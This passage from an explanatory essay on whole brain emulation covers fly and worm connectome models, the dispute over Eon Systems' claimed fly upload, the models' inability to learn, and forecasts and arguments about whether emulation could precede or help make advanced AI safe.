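The model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Usnea would have no effect on feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea used neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea neurons alone, the flies fed as poorly as if those neurons had been switched off. The model also did badly with some inhibitory neurons, because its neurons are all silent until something activates them, so there is no ongoing activity to inhibit.

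The fly model is consistent with the worm atlas because the two studies tested different kinds of prediction. Randi and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each neuron in the worm's head would respond to each of the others. Shiu and colleagues mostly made yes-or-no predictions about two well-studied reflexes, and warned that the model's exact firing rates were unlikely to be right. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 of the model's 127,400 neurons. The results support using wiring to trace short paths from a sense to a movement, but they are not evidence about the rest of the brain, which was inactive in the model.

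### Training a network that has a fly's wiring

A second fly model from 2024, by Lappalainen and colleagues, used training to find the missing settings. It covers the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 64 types of cell and tens of thousands of neurons. The team trained the network to work out how things are moving, as that part of the brain is thought to do. Training could change the properties of the cells and the strengths of their connections, but the map fixed which cells were connected.

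Cells of the same type shared their settings, so the model had 734 free parameters, far more than the one in Shiu's model but very few for a trained network. The team had not trained the model on brain recordings, but its predictions matched the activity that other researchers had recorded from flies in dozens of experiments.

This is a promising answer to the parameter problem. If only a few settings let a given wiring diagram do its job, a modeller can find them without measuring every cell. But the modeller has to know what the job is. Though people have a good idea of what a motion detector should do, nobody can write down the task of the parts of a brain that handle memory or planning. Emulation was also supposed to work without anyone having to understand what each part of a brain is for.

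### Eon's fly in a simulated body

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had copied a fruit fly into a computer. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal". A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, beside a display of flickering neurons.

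Two days later Eon Systems published a much more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). A team of five, including Philip Shiu, who had joined the company, had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. When the virtual fly touched food or gathered dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It ran the brain for 15 milliseconds, read the activity of a few selected neurons, moved the body for 15 milliseconds and began again.

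| What the fly did | Neurons the program read | What produced the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Walked forward | oDN1 | a controller trained to imitate real flies walking |
| Turned | DNa01 and DNa02 | the same walking controller |
| Cleaned its antennae | neurons known to trigger grooming | a separate grooming controller |
| Ate | MN9 | a feeding movement in the body model |

The wiring therefore helped determine when the simulated fly walked, turned, groomed or ate, but not how it moved its legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon's model has none of them. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, but Eon used only a handful. The team chose by hand how strongly each of the ones it used should affect the body.

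Eon Systems compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means the walking, the most lifelike part of the video, did not come from the brain. The flickering visual neurons came from Lappalainen's model, and Eon described their activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

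Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published later that month, praised the engineering but argued that a few rules (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video without the brain model. The criticism came from supporters of brain emulation as well as sceptics. Carboncopies, which supports it, warned of "science by press release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

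Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of the *worm's* wiring to a fly's body and trained a separate network to translate between them, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga as saying that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, and said he might prefer to call Eon's fly a "digital twin" or "embodied model".

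Brunton's experiment is a good warning about lifelike movement, but it differs from Eon's. Her group trained the link between brain and body. Eon says it set the link by hand, although The Transmitter reports that Eon used training there too. Reviewers of Brunton's paper, *The digital sphinx*, supported the criticism of Eon but wanted better evidence. They asked the group to replace the worm's wiring with a random or shuffled network and see whether the fly still walked. One reviewer pointed out that the worm's neurons can produce rhythms, which the trained network might be using to time the fly's steps.

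Eon could run the same kind of test. Shiu had already shown that shuffling the connections stops the brain model from responding to sugar, so the wiring probably affects when the virtual fly eats. If Eon published the results of shuffling the connections in the whole system, other researchers could see which of its behaviours depend on the wiring.

### Where the 91 percent came from

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy", and many people repeated the figure. It matches the share of 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues had found to be correct in 2024. Those predictions came from the brain model alone, before it had a body, and covered questions such as whether a neuron would respond to water or whether activating it would make a fly extend its proboscis. No comparison with a real fly had shown the virtual fly's walking, grooming or foraging to be 91 percent accurate.

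Launch material reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says that the earlier model "predicted motor behavior" with 95 percent accuracy. That figure is probably the result for the 106 types of neuron.

A fly also does far more than the experiments covered. None of the 164 predictions was about flying, courting, fighting or learning, so even a score of 100 percent would not have shown whether the model could reproduce those behaviors.

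### Why the models cannot learn

In Shiu's model, the effect of one neuron on another depends on the number of synapses between them, a constant, and a sign. None of these changes while the model runs, so the virtual fly responds the same way each time it meets the same food, unless its other inputs differ. It also never gets hungry or full, and Andregg acknowledged that it could not form long-term memories.

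Adding a rule for changing the synapses would be easy, but nobody knows the right one. Suppose that two synapses have the same strength when the animal dies and look identical in a scan. Had the animal lived, one would have grown 10 percent stronger each time the animal smelled a certain odour with food, and the other 10 percent weaker. After ten such meals, the first would have been 2.6 times its strength at death, and the second about a third of it.

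A model with fixed synapses might still contain old memories, if the animal stored them in differences that a scan can detect. It could then pass Sandberg and Bostrom's test, in which researchers train an animal before scanning it, but it could never learn anything new. This is a serious defect in a route to AI, because an emulation that can't remember instructions from a few hours earlier would be of little use as a worker.

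Neuroscientists have measured how some kinds of synapse change over seconds or minutes, but changes over hours and days are much harder to follow in a whole nervous system. A worm can tolerate sessions of 5 to 15 minutes under the microscope, adding up to a few hours over a life of about two weeks. Zanichelli and colleagues found that in every species they studied, the longest recordings covered less than 1% of the animal's life. No one has observed all of an animal's synapses as it learned something and remembered it the next day.

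### Whether a scan must include molecules

Some researchers think that nobody will work out the rules of learning until scans show far more chemistry. How a synapse changes depends on its receptors, its other proteins and chemicals that reach it from elsewhere, and electron microscope images show hardly any of this. Even the worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides and has about 150 receptors for them, and biologists have identified 461 pairs of neuropeptide and receptor that work together. If the rule at each synapse depends on that synapse's mixture of molecules, a map of the wiring will never be enough to work out the rule.

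Zanichelli and colleagues agree that current scans leave out too much, but reply that experiments can show which molecules matter. They propose recording activity, mapping the wiring and measuring the molecules in the same individual worm, fish or fly. Researchers could then build a model with all of these details, remove them one kind at a time and see when its predictions fail. If most details turned out not to matter, scans of larger brains could omit them. If neurons of the same type followed the same rules, researchers could measure a few and apply the results to the rest.

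The experiments on neuropeptides show that this approach can work. Randi and colleagues removed a class of signals from the worm and measured how much better the wiring then predicted its responses. Shiu and colleagues traced one of their model's errors to a single type of neuron and found a probable cause. Neither experiment would be possible in a person, and both were about signalling, not learning. But researchers could use the same method to study how synapses change.

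This would be hard even in a worm, whose tough skin often keeps out the dyes that expansion microscopy uses to show molecules. Young zebrafish may be better subjects, because they are transparent and researchers can already record from about 80 percent of their brains.

The answers might also not apply to larger animals. Neuropeptides may be unusually important in the worm because they can drift quickly between cells in such a small body. In a mammal's brain they might act more slowly or over a smaller area. A mammal may have ways of learning that a worm lacks. Emulating small animals could therefore show that a detail matters in at least one brain, but could not prove that a human emulation can leave a detail out.

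Two readers of the essay on Eon's fly disagreed about how much this uncertainty matters. One argued that brains, like artificial networks, can tolerate many small errors, and that single neurons should matter less as brains get bigger. The other replied that this is true of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not of an error that affects every synapse the same way. A tiny dose of LSD changes a person's whole experience, and a model that left out one important chemical signal could be wrong everywhere. The first reader answered that even a small sample of real neurons would reveal such a mistake. This is plausible for a drug that acts within minutes, but a mistake in the learning rules might not show up until the model had been running for days.

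## What is expected of brain emulation in 2026

Forecasts for a human brain emulation now range from the late 2040s to the next century. Most forecasts put AI that matches human experts much earlier, so people still interested in emulation argue mainly about how soon it could follow advanced AI and whether anyone should try to speed it up.

### Dates for a human emulation

Schons gives the most detailed forecast. He thinks researchers could emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, in three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could come ten years later and the human one 20 to 50 years later.

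The mouse date looks early. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), a collection of views from brain researchers at MIT, gives an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a mouse wiring diagram alone. Schons assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading. His forecast also depends on inferring a living brain's activity from dead tissue, which he calls speculative and underexplored.

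MIT researchers disagree about the prospects for brain emulation. Ila Fiete, who studies how brains compute, thinks uploading could be possible, but notes that nobody knows what most of the brain's circuits do. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone could do it with current knowledge. Davy Deng, a doctoral student working towards a digital worm, says that people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions brain emulation, while people in Boston tend to look suspicious.

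In 2016 Hanson complained that nobody had surveyed neuroscientists about emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?*, including a group who specialise in how brains store memories. About 70 percent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but they disagreed on which physical details matter. Their median dates for a successful emulation were around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

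Most of these neuroscientists don't work on emulation, so they may not know how quickly scanning is improving. But they have less reason than emulation's supporters to be hopeful. The two groups disagree even about the smallest animals. Schons expects a fly emulation about a decade before the median neuroscientist expects a worm emulation, so results from small animals should show by the mid-2030s whose forecasts were closer.

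Forecasting websites give dates in between. In October 2025, 173 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and their combined estimate was November 2073. A play-money market on Manifold, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, stood at 38 percent in December 2025, but traders had bet very little on it.

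| Forecast | Mouse | Human | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | 2030s, or up to 10 years later | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | researchers first emulate a smaller brain |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | not given | "likely a few decades away" | none |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | not given | November 2073 | none |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025 | about 2065 | about 2125 | none |
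| Manifold market, December 2025 | not given | 38% chance before 2053 | no other human-level AI by then |

### Dates for AI that matches experts

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

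Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is several years earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, and full automation is harder than matching people at most mental work. The order isn't certain, because Erdil's median leaves a 50% chance that full automation comes later. But emulation would come first only if AI progressed more slowly than Erdil expects and emulation met a schedule that Schons calls optimistic.

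In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave brain emulation a 1 percent chance of coming first. The question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, requires the emulated human to be functioning, lasting and sane, and to arrive before any other digital system that can match people in most or all core mental abilities. If neither exists by 2060, the question has no answer, so the 1 percent doesn't cover a future in which both arrive later.

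### What earlier supporters say now

Daniel Eth argued in a 2017 paper that it would be better for emulation to arrive before AI designed from scratch. He later wrote in a comment on the Manifold market that he used to be much more optimistic about getting emulation before AGI, but had become "a lot more pessimistic on it over time".

Kurzweil's forecast never depended on emulation coming first. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his old date of 2029 for human-level AI and expected uploads of people to follow later. Sandberg is still interested in the technology. He called the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues "the most useful quantitative update" he had seen on the roadmap, but he was praising its data rather than making a forecast.

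In 2023 Schons thought brain emulation was absurd, but he now thinks his readers may live to see it. He took up the subject because he hoped that AI models would share human values if researchers transferred thought and behaviour to them directly from brains. He writes that he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing, and he mostly recommends emulation as a tool for science and medicine.

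### How soon emulation could follow AI

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that a powerful AI might help to complete an emulation. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on *LessWrong*, djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and concludes that completing a human emulation with its help would take at least about another year after that.

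The calculation assumes that a superintelligent AI would design the experiments, write the software and proofread the brain map at almost no cost. What remains is laboratory work, most of which has to happen in order:

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules by which neurons respond and learn | 3 to 12 months | each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature, and the work needs at least two batches |
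| Scan a mouse, emulate it and compare it with real mice | 2 to 4 months | each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's estimate is about 6 months if everything works the first time and, more realistically, more than 12.

The first step is the least certain, because it includes the rules for learning. To find them, a laboratory would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, preserve it at a chosen moment and measure its molecules. This destroys the neuron, so each one can be measured only once. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, but a million might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

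A computer could simulate the molecules instead. In one recent benchmark, simulating ten seconds of activity in one signalling pathway, in one tiny branch of a neuron, took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Simulating enough of the chemistry for long enough to study learning would cost between $20,000 and $2 million per measurement, compared with $30 to $100 in the laboratory. But an AI might find a much more efficient way to run the simulation, while laboratory experiments would still have to wait for neurons to mature.

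More equipment would make scanning faster. A light-microscope scan that takes a year with 16,000 instruments would take three months with 64,000, which would cost $11 billion to $16 billion at today's prices. This is roughly in line with the $10 billion that djbinder allows for equipment.

The estimate could be too short. It counts from the arrival of AGI but relies on help from a superintelligence, which might arrive later. Schons, who was not writing about superintelligence, doubts that AI's gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, since much of the work involves handling tissue and many of the skills take years to learn. Testing also takes time, because checking whether an emulated mouse changes over three months as a real one does requires observing a real mouse for three months. The memo acknowledges that long-term behaviour is particularly hard to check, and that a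 cautious project might emulate a monkey before a person.

The timeline could also be too long if a superintelligence invented a better way to scan brains. The memo's author admits not having looked hard for one but is sceptical, partly because no known channel could carry petabytes of data out of a living brain without damaging it. Getting a sensor close enough to every synapse seems a harder problem, though, than sending out the data.

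Forecasters are much less hopeful than the memo. As of December 2024, the combined estimate from 49 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* was 1.5 percent. The memo and the forecast are partly compatible, because the memo calculates how fast a well-funded project could go with superintelligent help, while the forecasters also had to consider whether anybody would start one.

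### The case for hurrying

Some people want emulation sooner because they hope it would make the arrival of advanced AI safer. In a 2017 paper, Eth accepted that AI designed from scratch would eventually follow emulation and become more powerful. But he argued that emulated people would have a better chance of building it safely, because they could think faster and perhaps better than biological people.

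In 2023 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, "maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". He discussed it with Sandberg and others in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The plan's appeal was that people could copy existing safety researchers and run them faster, without having to slow down AI or find a way to make the researchers more productive. The participants also saw an advantage in already knowing roughly how human minds go wrong.

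The plan requires a good way to check that software can work out how a brain works from a scan. Sandberg proposed starting with an artificial network whose function is known. Researchers would convert it into a model made of realistic neurons, fold that into a three-dimensional shape like brain tissue, and simulate the images a microscope would produce. They would then test whether their software could recover the original function from the images. This would be a cheap way to find mistakes, but it couldn't reveal a biological process that the researchers had left out of the model.

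Emulating researchers to speed them up may not help much if the emulations can't run very fast. djbinder calculates that, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At five times human speed, the chip has 20 microseconds for each update, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even for the arithmetic.

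Emulated researchers would gain a few years of thinking time for each year that passed, whereas supporters around 2010 imagined thousands. If the chips cost $40,000 an hour and the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour of an emulated researcher's work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

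These figures are for current chips, and an emulation would run on later ones. In June 2026 the combined estimate of the running cost in Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was about $5,300 for each hour the emulation experiences, with a range from $90 to $236,000. But cheaper chips would also make other AI cheaper to run.

According to the memo, an upload might also be untrustworthy. Drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences change how people learn and feel, and an error in the upload's learning rules could have similar effects. An upload of a reliable person might therefore behave like someone who was drunk or insane. Researchers could look for such problems before giving the upload any responsibility, but some might take months to appear.

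### The case against hurrying

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) revives the worry from 2011 that partial progress would speed up other AI. Its author agrees that a complete emulation would be very valuable, but expects most projects to stop partway, after working out some of what makes human brains so capable, such as how neurons learn. AI companies are better than emulation researchers at turning such knowledge into products, and the author thinks the knowledge would probably leak even from a secret project.

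A project could try to avoid this by leaving out learning and copying only the brain's fast electrical signals. But the emulation would be accurate for only seconds or perhaps a minute, and the essay's author thinks it would be no more useful than a language model. The project could also train a network to fill in whatever the scan missed. This might make the emulation more capable but less like a person, and so weaken the reason for trusting it.

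The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that employs a neuroscientist who hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". This is good evidence that AI developers want such knowledge, but not that emulation research can supply it. Little has passed from neuroscience to AI in recent years. The essay accepts this and attributes it to brain emulation not yet being advanced enough to be useful, which makes the argument hard to test in advance.

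In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that a project aimed at complete human emulation would probably do harm, but defended brain mapping. In his view, the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, and small laboratories can already study it without a map of the whole brain. A complete map would reveal more about the deeper regions that produce human drives. He thinks these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers describe about ten a year. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries. He thinks a map would help researchers find the groups involved in kindness or loneliness, and hopes this knowledge could help people design AI with good motives.

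The memo's author thinks that emulation research would hardly affect the speed of AI. Suppose that neuroscience contributes 3 percent of AI's progress, and that $100 million is 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Then spending that amount on emulation would speed up AI by:

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days for each year until AGI

This average is for ordinary research, so it doesn't refute the essay, which is about a project that gets most of the way to an emulation. The organisers of the 2023 discussion also suggested that if AGI is coming soon anyway, the danger of speeding it up through brain research may no longer matter much.

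The same short wait for AGI weakens the case *for* hurrying, because an emulation would probably come too late to help. djbinder thinks emulation could reduce the danger from AI only if governments halted further AI development long enough for someone to finish one. The memo multiplies three guesses to estimate what $100 million would achieve:

- a 0.3 percent chance that the money, by bringing emulation forward about nine days, gets it finished just before the halt collapses
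- a 1 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety *and* that countries would agree to a halt
- a reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if both are true

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 × 10^-6

The money would therefore reduce the risk by three in a million. Someone more hopeful about uploads could reasonably make the second guess several times higher, and the reduction would still be small. This estimate depends most on the claim that $100 million saves only nine days. The memo's reason for that claim is that an advanced AI would soon redo most of the work people had done before it arrived.

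### What could still put emulation first

Emulation would come sooner with funding on the scale that AI receives. djbinder thinks hundreds of billions of dollars would make a meaningful difference, but considers such funding unlikely before AGI. The field is also too small to use the money quickly, because training people and building laboratories would take years. The memo predicts almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. Davidad was more optimistic about what money could do, but even his date of 2040 would put emulation after AI unless AI takes at least as long as Erdil expects.

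In the 2023 discussion, davidad estimated the cost of scanning a human brain. Expanding the brain and spinal cord 11-fold in each direction would give them a volume of 1.9 cubic metres, and he assumed that one light microscope could image 10^-14 cubic metres a second:

1.9 ÷ 10^-14 = 1.9 × 10^14 seconds ≈ 6 million microscope-years

Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. Sandberg and the others compared the floor space the microscopes would need to that of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada.

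A much cheaper scan is possible in principle. Davidad estimated that X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could do it for about $3 billion. His plan would use 300 X-ray stations for ten years and assumes that imaging becomes ten times faster. X-rays can distinguish very few chemical labels, so the plan would work only if the shape of a neuron and its synapses revealed which proteins they contained. Davidad thought membrane proteins were about 70 percent likely to be an obstacle. The memo's author doubts that X-rays will ever be faster than electron microscopes at the necessary resolution, since X-rays have so far imaged only specks of tissue tens of micrometres across.

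Even if faster light microscopes cut the price of scanning to about $4 billion, a thirtieth of davidad's figure, emulation would still require the rules by which the brain learns, which a scan would not supply.

A long halt in AI development would give emulation researchers time to find those rules. In an exchange with Byrnes, the essay's author thought that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AI considerably. Byrnes thought this extraordinarily unlikely because it would mean discouraging basic research worldwide. The memo gives a 10 percent chance that countries could agree on a halt if emulation turned out to be useful.

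If the halt began now, it would also have to last more than 20 years for emulation to come first on Schons's optimistic schedule, and about a century on the median neuroscientist's. Of these forecasts, only the 38 percent on Manifold assumes no AGI, and even then traders thought an upload before 2053 was less likely than not. A halt that began after AGI could be much shorter, because existing AI systems could help with the research. Emulation might then arrive before superintelligence, but it would still come after human-level AI.
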